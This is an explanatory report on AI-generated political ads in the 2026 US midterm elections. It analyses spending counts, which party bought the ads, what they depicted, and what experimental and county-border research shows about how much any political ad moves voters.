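# AI-generated political ads in the 2026 US midterms and their effect on voters

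## The finding about AI ads in 2026 and how an ad's effect is measured

The United States held midterm elections on November 3, 2026, for every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. This was the first American election in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads, which are political ads that use generative AI to create or alter at least some of their images, video or voices. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting such ads, more than 3,000 times what they spent in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

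Later in November, two news organisations reported on the ads' effect. Maham Javaid of NPR, the American public radio network, reported that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reached a similar but more cautious conclusion on November 12 in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway…* (2026). Experts cited in the article's summary thought the real harm "may have been done elsewhere", in deeper divisions and weaker trust. Neither the headline nor the summary includes a number or the name of a study. Both also combine ads that American campaigns ran openly with influence operations, which are covert efforts by foreign states or their agents to shape opinion in another country, although the two subjects call for different evidence.

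On October 24, ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) described the electoral impact of the ads as still to be seen. The most obvious new fact between that article and CNA's was the election result, which on its own is weak evidence about any one thing that campaigns did beforehand. A week after CNA's report, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) gave an account of a meeting of researchers and policy experts at Georgetown University. It said that "fundamental questions remain" about how reliable and effective AI is in elections. That account also covers election offices and opinion polling, but its wording suggests that the field had not just settled whether the technology moves voters.

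"Did not seem to sway" can mean that researchers used methods good enough to detect an effect and found none. It can also mean that hardly anyone looked, or that their methods were too weak to detect one. Research on AI in the previous presidential election was mostly of the second kind. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes five collections of AI-made election content from the United States and abroad, compiled by its own team, *Wired*, Rest of World, the German Marshall Fund and researchers at Purdue University. Four of them held fewer than 100 examples each. The Purdue collection, which included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017, held just under 500, and Brookings judged even that to be nowhere near representative of what was online. With so few examples, researchers could say little about the effect of AI-made content, so finding no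 sign of influence was very weak evidence that there was none.

Counts of AI-generated political ads improved in 2026. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 such ads by October but called its estimate "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to spot. Even a complete count would show only how much campaigns used these ads, not whether the ads influenced voters.

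AI-generated ads are easy to confuse with ads paid for by the AI industry. This report is about ads made with AI, whoever paid for them. In the same election, AI companies and their investors funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the Republicans these committees backed lost, and so did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Those defeats are evidence about the political influence of the AI industry's money. An AI super PAC may buy ads filmed entirely with cameras and actors, and a candidate with no ties to the industry may run AI-generated ones, though some ads could be both AI-generated and paid for by an AI super PAC.

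### Opinions, votes and winners

The word "sway" can mean at least three things. An ad may change what people think of a candidate, how or whether they vote, or who wins. Evidence for one of these effects is often poor evidence for the next.

An ad can lower voters' opinion of a candidate without changing how they vote. Xinhua described an ad in which AI-made images showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton beneath the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Its sponsor presumably wanted Republicans to see it. If some did and thought worse of the candidate, many of them might still vote for him because they like the alternative even less. Others might already have decided against him, so the ad would only harden their choice. An ad can also affect voting with little change in opinion. A lukewarm supporter who sees it and feels tired of the race may stay at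 home, still preferring him to his rival.

Whether an ad changes who wins depends on how many votes it shifts and how close the race is. Suppose a million people vote in a two-way race, 400,000 of them see an ad, and 1% of those viewers switch from the opponent to the sponsor because of it. Each of these 4,000 people takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by 8,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points of the total. If they had stayed home instead of voting for the opponent, the gap would have changed by about half as much. The 0.8-point change would be enough for the sponsor to win a race they would otherwise have lost by half a point, but persuading the same number of people would not change the winner of a race with a ten-point gap.

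So the same persuasive power can look decisive or useless depending on where the sponsor spends the money, and most voters don't live in places with close races. The absence of a seat that an AI-generated ad obviously flipped is some evidence about the third claim, but very little about the other two.

The national result also doesn't show whether the ads worked. About 90% of the AI-generated ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, by the count that Deck reported, and the Republicans lost both houses. But measuring the ads' effect would require comparing that result with how the election would have gone without them, which nobody observed. The Republicans might have done worse without the ads, or better, or the same.

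In September 2026 the trade publication Campaigns & Elections covered a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads to AI-generated ones. This finding doesn't answer any of the three versions of the question. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) treated the preference as a measure of performance, which it may be for a company that wants people to enjoy its commercials. In politics, whether viewers like an ad is beside the point. Plenty of people say they hate attack ads, but asking viewers which version they preferred can't show whether those ads change anyone's view of the target.

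### Why researchers assign ads by chance

An ad's persuasion effect is the change in opinion or vote choice caused by seeing it. Researchers usually give this effect in percentage points. If 50% of people would support a candidate without seeing the ad and 52% would after seeing it, the persuasion effect is 2 points.

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can mislead, because campaigns don't show ads to a random slice of the public. Suppose a campaign aims an ad at voters who lean against its candidate, 40% of whom would support the candidate without the ad. The ad raises support in this group to 42%. Support is 50% among voters the campaign didn't target. Someone comparing the two groups would find support 8 points lower among viewers and might well conclude that the ad backfired, even though it raised their support by 2 points.

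A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit a few thousand people and have a computer randomly assign each of them to one of two groups. One group watches the ad, while the control group watches nothing or something irrelevant, such as a commercial for a shop. Then everyone answers the same questions about the candidates. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in party, age, attention to politics and everything else, including things nobody asked about. Any difference in the answers, beyond what luck in the assignment would produce, comes from the ad.

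The choice of control group determines what an experiment on AI-generated ads measures. If the control group sees no political ad, the experiment measures the effect of the whole ad, including its message. If the control group sees the same message filmed by a camera crew, the experiment measures the effect of using AI. An ad could persuade voters in the first comparison and show no difference in the second, which would still suit a campaign that used AI mainly to save money on filming. "AI ads don't sway voters" could loosely summarize a null result from either comparison, so its meaning depends on which comparison was made.

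The average can also hide movement in both directions. Suppose an ad wins over 3% of the people who see it, while another 3% turn against the sponsor because they resent the attack or the fakery. Political researchers call this loss of support backlash. The average effect is zero even though 6% of viewers changed sides, and a campaign that could tell the two groups apart could show the ad only to the people it would win over.

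### What two groups of 1,000 people can detect

Even with random assignment, two groups will differ a little by chance. The standard error measures how large such differences tend to be. If each group has 1,000 people and support for the candidate is close to 50%, the variance of each group's proportion of supporters is about 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.00025. The two variances add up to 0.0005, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is √0.0005, which is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

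Researchers normally use the standard error to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference they found. If they repeated the experiment many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval extends 4.4 points in each direction. Suppose support is 50.5% among those who saw the ad and 50% in the control group. The estimated effect is a gain of half a point, and the interval runs from a loss of about 3.9 points to a gain of about 4.9.

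That interval includes zero, so this is a null result, meaning the researchers cannot distinguish the effect from no effect. But it also includes a gain of 4 points and a loss of 3, either of which would be large enough to decide many close races. It is correct to report that the ad had no significant effect, but the experiment hardly supports the much stronger claim that the ad doesn't work.

Before running a study, it helps to know the smallest detectable effect, which is how large the true effect must be for the study to be likely to detect it. This depends on the significance level and the power. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often researchers will accept a false alarm when the true effect is zero. The power, usually 80%, is how often they want to detect a real effect of the given size. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from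 zero. For estimates to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 2.24 points, the smallest detectable effect is about 6.3 points.

Six points is a very large effect for one ad to have on vote choice. If the true effect were 1 point, two groups of 1,000 would produce a significant result only about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance if the ad had no effect. To detect a 1-point effect reliably, the standard error must be about 6.3 times smaller. Because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the groups must be about 39 times larger.

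| People in each group | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points either way) | Smallest detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 39,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With 39,000 people in each group, a null result becomes informative. An estimate of 0.1 points would have an interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the researchers could fairly say that any effect of the ad was smaller than a point. They could not say that the effect was zero, because even a larger experiment would only narrow the range.

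Effects on undecided voters, whom campaigns care about most, are even harder to detect. If one person in ten is undecided, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group has only about 100 undecided voters in each, and by the same formula the smallest detectable effect among them is close to 20 points. A study can therefore report no effect among undecided voters even if the ad moved many of them.

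Small studies can also overstate an ad's effect. With groups of 1,000, an estimate must be at least 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1 point, every significant result will therefore be at least four times too large or in the wrong direction. So readers have some reason to doubt a single experiment in which an AI-generated ad shifted support by 7 points, especially if other teams ran similar studies, found no effect and didn't publish the results.

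The most useful way to detect smaller effects without a very large sample is to ask people about the candidates before they see anything. Most of the variation in their later answers comes from existing loyalties, and researchers can subtract that part. If the earlier answers account for three quarters of the variation, the standard error halves, and researchers can detect an effect of about 3 points instead of 6 with 1,000 people in each group. Detecting a 1-point effect then takes a little under 10,000 people in each group. Researchers can also pool many small experiments, provided that the ads are similar enough for their average effect to be meaningful.

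Measuring an ad's effect is even harder outside a survey, because people skip ads. Suppose researchers randomly assign some households to receive an ad online and others to receive none, and only half of the people in the first group watch it. A 1-point effect on those who watch becomes a half-point difference between the groups. Detecting half a point takes four times as many people as detecting a whole point, or about 157,000 in each group if nobody has answered any questions beforehand. Survey experiments avoid this problem by having everyone watch the ad, and in most of them participants answer questions within minutes. These experiments therefore measure an ad's effect on someone who has watched it and has not had time to forget it or see the other side's reply.

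## How many AI ads ran, who paid for them and what they showed

The amount campaigns and their allies spent on showing AI-generated ads is the closest thing to a measure of how many people watched them. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count, which included 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending. Most of the figures that journalists quoted later in the year come from updates to this count.

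By September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) listed ads that carried a disclaimer saying they used AI or manipulated content, and ads that journalists or the ad-tracking company AdImpact had reported as containing AI-generated material. It also listed ads that its coders, who watch ads and record their content, suspected of using AI, once the team had confirmed it. AdImpact estimated how much each ad's sponsor spent on showing it on broadcast television, on internet-connected televisions and online.

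All three methods are more likely to catch conspicuous ads. Reporters cover a fake video of a candidate saying something outrageous, and coders notice it, but both probably miss a synthetic shot of a wheat field. No federal rule requires a disclaimer on AI-generated ads, so a campaign that uses AI discreetly can usually go unnoticed. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said the project catches "the obvious deepfakes" but misses subtler uses, and the project describes all its totals as undercounts.

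The spending figures can also overstate the use of AI. The list includes ads that AI merely "enhanced", and it counts everything sponsors paid to show each ad. A 30-second commercial with two seconds of synthetic footage adds as much to the total as a fully synthetic one, if both had the same airtime. The $187 million is what campaigns spent on showing ads that had some AI in them, and they presumably spent far less on AI itself.

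| Date of count (2026) | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | – | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | over 70% |
| October 29 | 289 | $187 million | 82% | about 90% | – |

The counts are cumulative, so each row includes the ads in the rows above it. The $187 million cited in news reports after the election comes from the last row. Deck repeated the figure on November 12, crediting an article by Loreben Tuquero for the journalism institute Poynter, but the figure was two weeks old by then. In late November, the Wesleyan Media Project's list of releases still had nothing newer than October 30, so there was no post-election total to replace it.

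The final figure was probably somewhat higher. Recorded spending rose by $50 million between the two October counts. If the later count ends on October 25, like the other figures published with it, it leaves out the last nine days of the campaign. Spending at the same pace would have added about $32 million over those days, for a total of nearly $220 million.

### How much of the growth came from better detection

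*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads for the 2024 campaigns. Dividing $187 million by $50,000 gives 3,740, which fits Deck's "more than 3,000 times". But this multiple means very little, because the 2024 figure is so small that a minor error in it would change the multiple greatly. If the project had missed another $450,000 in 2024, the multiple would fall to 374, although AI-generated ads would still have been a negligible part of those campaigns.

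Researchers missed some AI-generated election content in 2024. A team at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, whose article Brookings published, searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries by hand for a small gray line that read "digitally created", because the data they had exported for keyword searches left out the AI labels. They ended up with 71 examples of AI in elections, some of which were not ads, such as Donald Trump's satirical AI-generated images on social media.

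Still, better detection can't explain much of the jump. Suppose researchers in 2024 found only 1% of what campaigns spent on AI-generated ads. The true figure would then have been about $5 million, and the 2026 total would still be 37 times as large, even if the 2026 count missed nothing. Spending could have stayed flat only if the 2024 count missed more than 99.9% of the money, which is very hard to believe because many of the examples that the New York University team collected had already been in the national news.

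Detection matters more for the growth within 2026. When the project published its first count in May, its coders had just started to look for AI and had not caught up with the ads already on air, so some of the fivefold increase by September must come from working through that backlog. But some of the increase was real. Twenty of the 33 ads on the May list had first appeared since the beginning of April, and Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, described a rapid increase over those two months.

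The same problem affects the last column of the table. The share of listed ads without a disclaimer rose from 52% in May to 69% in September. Campaigns may have become less willing to admit to using AI, but the rise could also reflect how the project found ads. Searching for disclaimers was one of the main ways it found its first ads, so the May list was bound to contain many ads that had them. The list then grew by 131 ads, of which about 96 (73%) had no disclaimer. That is roughly what one would expect if coders had begun to find the unlabelled ads that can't be found by searching for disclaimers.

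The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than any of these figures, since a label makes an ad much easier to find. In September, ads without a disclaimer were 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so sponsors spent more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one. Some campaigns disclosed their use of AI voluntarily, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

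### AI-generated ads as a share of all political ads

In May, the $19.7 million the project had found was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that sponsors had spent on ads in races for Congress and governor. By late October, total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). AI-generated ads accounted for at most 2.7% of that total.

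Most of this increase in share seems to have happened before September. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put total spending at just under $3 billion through August 9. The September count of AI-generated ads, which covered almost four more weeks, came to just under $80 million, so their share was already approaching 2.7%. Spending on them then more than doubled by the end of October, but so did spending on political ads in general. Campaigns spend most of their money near the end, whatever kind of ad they are buying, so the sharp rise in the autumn is weaker evidence of a rush towards AI than it appears.

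The $187 million is a smaller share, 1.6%, of the $11.6 billion in political ad spending that AdImpact projected for the whole cycle, as TV Technology's *Study* reported.

Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, put AI-generated ads at nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm ads. That share can't be right, because if the $137 million spent on AI-generated ads were a quarter of the total, the total would be only about $550 million. Sponsors spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks before October 12, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the whole cycle had already cost several billion dollars.

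The undercount is probably too small to make the claim true. A quarter of $7 billion is $1.75 billion, more than nine times what the project found. Even if the project had found only a third of the spending on AI ads, which would be a poor result for a team that was looking hard, the share would be about 8%. Subtle uses of AI might push it higher, especially if many editors now use AI for small repairs and backgrounds, but counting those would include many ads that most people wouldn't consider AI ads.

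So AI-generated ads were probably a small part of the political advertising that most voters saw, which limits what the national result could show about their effect. Even if they had worked unusually well, the other 97% of the spending would have accounted for most of advertising's effect. The national share is a poor guide to particular places, however, because ad budgets in different states are separate. Voters in a state with a heavily promoted deepfake could have seen it many times while voters elsewhere never saw one.

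Spending is also an imperfect measure of how many people watched, because a video posted on social media can reach a large audience through sharing and news coverage while adding very little to the total. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, posted on X an AI-generated video of his opponent. His campaign spent almost nothing on ads between September 8 and 27, when outside groups paid for more than four fifths of the advertising in the race.

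Counts of ad spending miss AI-generated campaign videos that spread without paid airtime. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, became well known partly through AI-generated videos of himself and his opponents, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared them on his own pages.

### Which party bought them

Republicans bought most of the AI-generated ads on every date in the table, both by number of ads and by money spent. In late October they had 82% of the ads and about 90% of the spending. Deck's summary gives 90% as the Republican share of the ads, but this is almost certainly the share of the money. Republican sponsors had about 178 of the 220 ads in mid-October, and they would have needed about 260 of the 289 ads at the end of the month to reach 90%. That would have taken 82 more Republican ads, but the list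 grew by only 69 ads in between.

The share of ads and the share of spending already differed in September, when Democratic sponsors had 11% of the ads and 14% of the spending. The few Democrats who used AI spent an average of roughly $620,000 per ad, compared with roughly $510,000 for Republicans. The remaining ads, from independent candidates and issue groups, had small budgets.

Republicans supplied around 95% of the increase in spending between the September and late-October counts. Their spending rose from about $66 million to $168 million, while spending by everyone else rose from about $14 million to $19 million. Some of the new Republican money may have gone to ads already on the list in September, since the number of Republican ads grew more slowly than the spending on them.

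Republicans' higher spending at the time explains only a little of the gap. They accounted for 58% of the spending in Senate races in the two weeks before October 12, far below their 88% share of AI-generated ads.

Spending figures also overstate the Republican share of the ads that viewers saw. When the project published its mid-October figures, Ridout explained that Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more for each ad. In those same two weeks, Republicans had 58% of the Senate spending but 54% of the broadcast airings. If the same was true of AI-generated ads, the Republican share of those that viewers saw would be somewhat below 90%, though still very large.

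The way the project finds ads could also distort the split. It is best at finding ads that make the news, and a video of an opponent saying something they never said is more newsworthy than a synthetic background. If Democrats used AI mostly for backgrounds and editing, many of their ads would be missing from the list, and there is no good way to tell how many. But an even split in late-October spending would require about $150 million of undiscovered Democratic ads, and it seems unlikely that journalists and coders would miss that much while finding $168 million on the other side.

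Sponsors included party organisations, candidates and outside groups. By April the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republicans also used AI against one another. In a northern Kentucky primary, deepfake ads attacked both Thomas Massie, the sitting congressman, and Ed Gallrein, who beat him, according to a local report that PolitiFact (2026) cited.

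### What the ads showed

Ads described as "AI-generated" have little in common beyond the use of AI. Some could make viewers believe something happened that didn't. Others only make a candidate look silly, and in some the use of AI doesn't affect the message.

The ads that caused the most alarm made a real opponent appear to speak. In Paxton's video, a fake version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. This is a deepfake in the strict sense, a synthetic video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The crayon suggests that the scene is a joke, but the speech is more of a problem because voters expect politicians to talk about religion and gender, and someone who doubts the crayon may still assume that the words are his. Talarico replied that he had tried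 to ban deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading".

Other ads showed their targets in invented scenes without inventing speech for them. One ad in the Maine governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* describing Republican ads that placed opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing congresswoman. Such an image suggests that the two people are close without making an explicit claim that a fact-checker could test, and it looks like proof to a viewer who mistakes it for a photograph.

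Campaigns could make such pictures long before generative AI by cutting and pasting photographs. A moving scene with natural light and a hand on a shoulder is harder to recognise as a fake and may be more memorable. Researchers would need experiments to measure how much this adds to the old technique, because they can't judge it from the ads alone.

At the other extreme, some ads are open parody. One of the Republican committee's spots attacked Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates in the style of a video game, and Pratt's videos often used scenes inspired by comic books. Viewers are unlikely to think these events happened. If such an ad works, it does so through ridicule, like a newspaper cartoon, but it can still include a false claim about what a candidate believes or has done.

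The boundary between parody and deepfake is blurred. FiftyPlusOne described another ad against Talarico, in which a fake version of him sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music* and praises gender transitions for minors. Like Paxton's video, it uses a real person's face and voice to present words he never said. Most viewers would know that the performance was invented, but they might not know whether Talarico actually holds the position he sings about.

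The least dramatic ads use AI for a background or a narrator. Rogelberg gave the example of a synthetic handshake where a campaign would once have bought stock footage. Glueck, in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, mentioned odd voice-overs. A viewer who mistakes the synthetic handshake for a real one learns nothing false about the candidates, because the stock footage would also have shown strangers. A background can deceive if the ad presents it as evidence, such as a burning street supposedly in the opponent's city or a huge crowd at a rally that drew fifty people. So can a synthetic voice that imitates a real person, but an ad that uses one counts as a deepfake.

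Ridout warned that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still be influenced by the misinformation in it. Someone might watch the singing Talarico, know that the footage is fake and still come away with a wrong idea of his views. Human-made attack ads have always been able to mislead viewers in this way, with an actor or a misleading quotation.

Viewers are also more likely to make the first mistake when they aren't watching closely. Glueck described scenes that look real until the viewer examines them, and few people examine a political ad on a phone or during a break in a football game. A disclaimer in small type may not help them much.

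The Wesleyan totals combine all these types. The project is most likely to catch deepfakes and most likely to miss synthetic backgrounds. The $187 million total through late October is therefore a minimum for spending on all AI-generated ads, but probably well above what campaigns spent on showing ads that could fool anybody.

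## How much political ads of any kind move voters

Most political ads change very few votes, so an AI-generated ad that changed very few would be performing normally. Even so, campaigns for federal office and governor spent more than $5 billion on television and radio ads in the 2024 election cycle and another $1.3 billion on Meta's and Google's platforms, according to *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026).

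Estimates of how much one ad changes vote choice range from about zero to a little over 2 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from how soon researchers surveyed people after the ad and whether people had a choice about watching it.

### Ads shown to people in surveys

The largest collection of ad tests comes from campaigns themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomised experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests ads online. The experiments tested 617 video ads with more than 500,000 participants, who watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a topic such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

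The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 1.2 points in other 2020 races. The 2018 figure is the least reliable because participants that year could answer "no opinion", and those who had seen the public service announcement did so more often, which makes the two groups harder to compare. But the archive includes every Swayable test of this kind, so campaigns couldn't inflate the averages by withholding poor results.

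Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, most ads in the lower 2020 races moved support by 0.3 to 2.1 points. An AI-generated Senate ad that gained 2 points in a similar test would be near the top of that range, and one that gained 7 points would be far above it.

An ad's success is hard to predict. The researchers had assistants code each ad's tone, messenger, emotional appeal, production quality and other features. Almost none of these predicted success consistently from one election to the next, and high production quality was not an exception. If AI mainly makes cheap ads look expensive, these results give little reason to expect it to win extra votes.

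A 2016 academic project produced a similar estimate for presidential ads. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people, testing new ads week by week during the campaign. The control group watched a car insurance commercial. On average, the ads moved vote choice by 0.7 points in the intended direction, with a standard error of 0.7, so the 95% interval is about −0.7 to 2.1.

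That estimate is nearly identical to Swayable's 0.8 points for the 2020 presidential race, but only Swayable's is clearly distinguishable from zero. Swayable's presidential tests had about 300,000 participants, and the difference in precision is enough to explain why one result counts as "no significant effect" and the other as "a small effect".

Coppock and colleagues also showed that their weekly results could have been misleading on their own. Only four of the 59 experiments found a significant effect on how favourably people viewed a candidate, and three of those effects were the opposite of what the sponsor wanted. Someone who saw only these four might have concluded that attack ads backfire in October. Across all the experiments, the results varied about as much as they would by chance.

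### Ads and other contact in real campaigns

A field experiment is closer to real life than a survey. Researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign will contact, then measure the voters' choices in a later survey or in the election returns.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, covering mail, phone calls, home visits, television and online ads. They summarised the average effect as zero. Their best guess from the existing experiments was that contact within two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

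For ads, that conclusion rests on little evidence. Most of the experiments on impersonal contact tested mail. Only two of the late-campaign estimates were for television, with intervals of −2.2 to 1.4 points and −2.3 to 4.7 points, and the two for online ads were less precise still. Kalla and Broockman acknowledged that television and digital ads needed more research, and some has since appeared. In Florida's 2018 midterms, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised which areas received Facebook and Instagram ads and then compared precinct results. The ads appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times, and their effect on the Democratic vote share was small and fairly precisely estimated.

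A reasonable objection to experiments like these is that a single mailer is a tiny part of a campaign. One pollster compared such tests to checking whether eating one potato chip is unhealthy. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tried to answer this objection by testing a whole campaign. During the 2020 presidential race, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 ad impressions each. This cost $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, whose corrections leave the conclusions unchanged.

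The experiment measured turnout, because public records show whether people voted but not whom they chose. Average turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group (interval −0.30 to 0.17). The ads seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump, though the interval for the difference between these groups only just excludes zero.

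Even hundreds of ads per person barely changed who voted. The experiment can't show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate, which is the effect most relevant to the 2026 claim that AI-generated ads didn't sway voters.

### Comparing counties on either side of a television boundary

Researchers can also study vote choice by comparing places that happened to receive different amounts of advertising. American television stations broadcast to media markets, which are groups of counties around one or more cities, and campaigns buy airtime market by market. Market boundaries often run through the middle of a state, so neighbouring counties can have the same candidates for senator and governor but see very different numbers of ads.

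*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) used this method on more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. One of its examples is a pair of neighbouring rural Pennsylvania counties that each gave Mitt Romney about 58% of their vote in 2012. Indiana County is in the Pittsburgh television market, and Cambria County is in the Johnstown-Altoona market. If the Democrats out-advertise the Republicans only in the Pittsburgh market, and Indiana County then becomes slightly more Democratic relative to Cambria County, the ads are a plausible cause.

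In simplified form, the model is

V = βA + (county effect) + (pair-and-year effect) + error

where V is the Democratic share of the two-party vote in a county and A is the number of Democratic airings minus Republican airings over the last two months, in hundreds. The county effect absorbs anything permanent about a county, such as a long Republican tradition. The pair-and-year effect absorbs anything that hits both neighbours in one election, such as a scandal or a factory closure. What remains is β, the change in vote share for each 100-airing advantage.

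A crude comparison of counties in presidential elections suggests that 100 extra airings add 0.158 points. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces the estimate to 0.018 points, about a ninth as much. The crude estimate is presumably higher because campaigns tend to advertise where they expect to do well.

| Office | Gain from 100 extra airings, neighbouring counties (points) | Gain from 100 extra airings, all counties (points) | Cost per vote |
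|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | 0.027 | $365 |
| Senate | 0.038 | 0.055 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 0.087 | $125 |
| House | 0.084 | 0.091 | – |
| Attorney general | 0.192 | 0.260 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | 0.337 | – |

The method assumes that nothing else makes the two neighbouring counties' votes diverge in the year the ads run. That could fail if a campaign also held more rallies in the markets where it bought more airtime, or if local television news covered the race differently on the two sides of the border. The assumption is more plausible because the border areas leave out most big cities, so campaigns have little reason to plan their ad budgets around them. Sides and colleagues also checked whether future advertising appeared to affect past results, which would have suggested a hidden difference between the counties, and found that it generally didn't.

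Border counties may also not be representative of cities, although the estimates for all counties are similar. The data cover only broadcast television and end in 2018, so they leave out the streaming and online ads that campaigns now spend heavily on.

The gains in the table look tiny next to the results of the survey experiments. Each airing in the 2012 presidential race delivered an estimated 3 to 4 gross rating points, where 100 points equal one exposure for the average person in the market. A hundred extra airings therefore gave the average person three or four more chances to see an ad. If that moved the vote by 0.018 percentage points, each exposure moved it by around 0.005 points, compared with 0.8 points for one viewing in Swayable's presidential tests.

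The ratio is about 160 to 1. It is very rough, since the figures come from different elections and a television "exposure" can include an ad that plays while the viewer is out of the room. Still, an AI-generated ad that gains a point in a survey is likely to gain far less per viewing at the polls.

These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero. For impersonal contact close to an election, their average was 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83. A 1,000-airing advantage in a Senate race would be worth about 0.4 points by the border method, well inside that interval.

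### Why the effects are small

By autumn, most voters have a party and know which candidate belongs to it. Kalla and Broockman argue that ads therefore have little effect on how people vote. The voters an ad might persuade have usually already heard its arguments in the news, and fewer and fewer Americans hold views that would give them a reason to abandon their party.

Any persuasion tends to fade. Kalla and Broockman found four experiments in which researchers contacted voters early and then surveyed them again closer to the election, or in one case after it. In three of these, the campaign also used the same kind of contact late, so Kalla and Broockman could see its effect then too.

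| Type of contact and race | Effect of early contact, measured soon after | Effect of early contact, measured later | Effect of late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television ads, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Home visits, US Senate | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Home visits, state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | – |

The effects are in percentage points. The television row comes from an experiment that Gerber and colleagues ran with the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. The effect had vanished within a week, which is good evidence of decay. The last column is much weaker evidence that late ads don't work even briefly, because the 1.2-point estimate for television has a standard error of 1.8 points. The late ads could have had an effect of 4 points or none. In the Swayable tests, effects on candidates' favourability were smaller closer to the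 election, but effects on vote choice showed no clear decline.

The border-county results also suggest that timing matters. Summer ads had no effect on the election result, while ads in September and October did, by similar amounts. Voters may therefore forget a June deepfake by November, even if it caused an uproar.

Many people also ignore ads, which must explain part of the gap between surveys and real campaigns, but it can't explain all of it. In their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman worked with an organisation that sent canvassers to talk to voters at home. They compared people who heard a political message with people who opened the door and heard an unrelated one, so everyone in the comparison had a conversation. The average effect within two months of the 2016 election was still close to zero.

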